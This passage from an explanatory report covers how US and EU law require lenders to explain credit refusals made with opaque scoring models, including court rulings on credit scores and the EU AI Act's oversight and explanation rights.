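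The official commentary on the regulation describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a points-based score to find the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls are the reasons. The two methods can produce different reasons, as in this invented example.

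| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among people who just passed | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 25 | 30 |
| Existing debts | 15 | 22 | 28 |

The applicant falls furthest short on credit history (by 15 points) when compared with people who just passed, but on income (by 25 points) when compared with all applicants. Both answers are accurate, but they would lead the applicant to try different remedies.

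An opaque model has no points to compare, so a lender usually needs a post-hoc explanation such as a feature attribution. The result again depends on which typical values stand in for the applicant's own. The lender also doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Under the commentary, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short, so an applicant can receive a legally sufficient reason and still not know what to change.

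In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote that a lender can't use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders can't tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if that isn't the real reason. Circulars give the bureau's reading of the law and are not themselves binding. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check a circular's current status before relying on it. The withdrawals did not change the Act or the regulation, and lenders still have to give reasons.

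Other regulators still take the duty to explain refusals seriously. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC's November framework rates a system partly on whether its output can be traced to reasons good enough for a refusal notice.

These notices are most useful when the model has used a wrong fact. In the trials with doctors, explanations did not help experts reject more wrong outputs, but those doctors were judging other people's cases, while a rejected applicant knows their own history. An applicant who is told that "missed payments" were the reason, but has never missed one, knows something the lender doesn't and has a strong motive to point out the error.

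### When the score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions authorized by law. When the exception is based on consent or a contract, the person must at least be able to get human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

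Credit agencies could once argue that the article did not apply to them because they only supplied scores and banks made the decisions. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, made this argument after a woman who had been refused a loan asked how it had scored her. It gave her the score and a general outline of the method but withheld the weights as a trade secret.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's step counted as a decision, the applicant would have had no way to get the score explained, because the bank couldn't explain it and the agency that produced it wouldn't have made a decision.

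A bank can't avoid the ruling by having an employee sign each refusal if the employee almost always follows the score. The court set no threshold for how often is too often, but a log of overrides would be useful evidence. A bank that refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores probably draws strongly on the score, while one that refuses 600 after examining their income and savings can better argue that its staff decide. Reversing refusals at random to create that impression would add bad loans without giving anyone a fairer hearing.

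In February 2025 the court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that this means a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

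The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different personal data. A company can do this for an opaque model by changing an input and running the model again. It might find that the customer would have passed with €300 more monthly income. The customer learns more from this than from the word "income" on an American notice. But many different changes might have reversed the decision, and the company can choose which ones to report. The explanation also doesn't show that the difference should affect the decision.

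Companies can't refuse to explain an automated decision simply by calling the method a trade secret. They have to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Someone other than the developer can then check whether the explanation matches the model.

### Overrides and explanations in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is unusual in mentioning overrides directly. Article 14 requires the developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

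- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The EU AI Act lists scoring individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. Ordinary share trading isn't on the list. An organization that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

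Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of these safeguards, since training did not fully protect doctors from a model's errors. A lender could meet Article 14 with a well-designed screen and a training session and still have staff who rarely catch the model's errors.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a decision based on most kinds of listed high-risk system, if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization that made the decision must clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 can apply even when a person made a real choice after seeing the system's output. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

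Both articles were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone Article 14 to December 2, 2027, for credit scoring and the other listed uses. Article 86 is in a different chapter and kept its original date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were also postponed, so a rejected applicant may not be able to rely on it before December 2027.

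### Explaining, validating, supervising and stopping

These laws and guidelines take four approaches to a model that nobody can follow, and each suits a different kind of fault.

| Approach | Main examples | Fault it is best at catching | Fault it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | US refusal notices, GDPR, Article 86 | A wrong fact about one person | Poor calibration across all applicants |
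| Validate | US bank guidance | Predictions that no longer match outcomes | A rare error in an otherwise accurate model |
| Supervise | Article 14, OCC framework | A decisive fact missing from the record | Errors that look plausible, or come too fast |
| Be able to stop | SEC market access rule, EU kill function | A system that is rapidly causing losses | Ordinary-looking decisions made for bad reasons |

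Suppose a faulty data feed sets income to zero for 200 of a lender's 10,000 applicants. The model's overall accuracy hardly changes, and if it refuses all 200, none of them will have a repayment record that reveals the mistake, so validation could miss the fault for months. A reviewer with the applicants' payslips could spot it, as the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County spotted their faulty scores. Applicants could also spot it if they were told that they were refused because their income was too low.

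If a recession doubles the default rate, the lender will find the problem by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones. It can then recalibrate the model or tighten the cut-off. Explanations won't help, because every approved borrower's file may look sensible to a reviewer, and borrowers are unlikely to complain that the model was too generous.

The FDA's independent-review test combines explanation with supervision, because the doctor is supposed to examine the basis for a recommendation before acting on it. A loan officer with half an hour to consider an application can do the same, but nobody can review each order from a system that sends thousands a minute, so the only practical override there is a limit that someone set before trading began.
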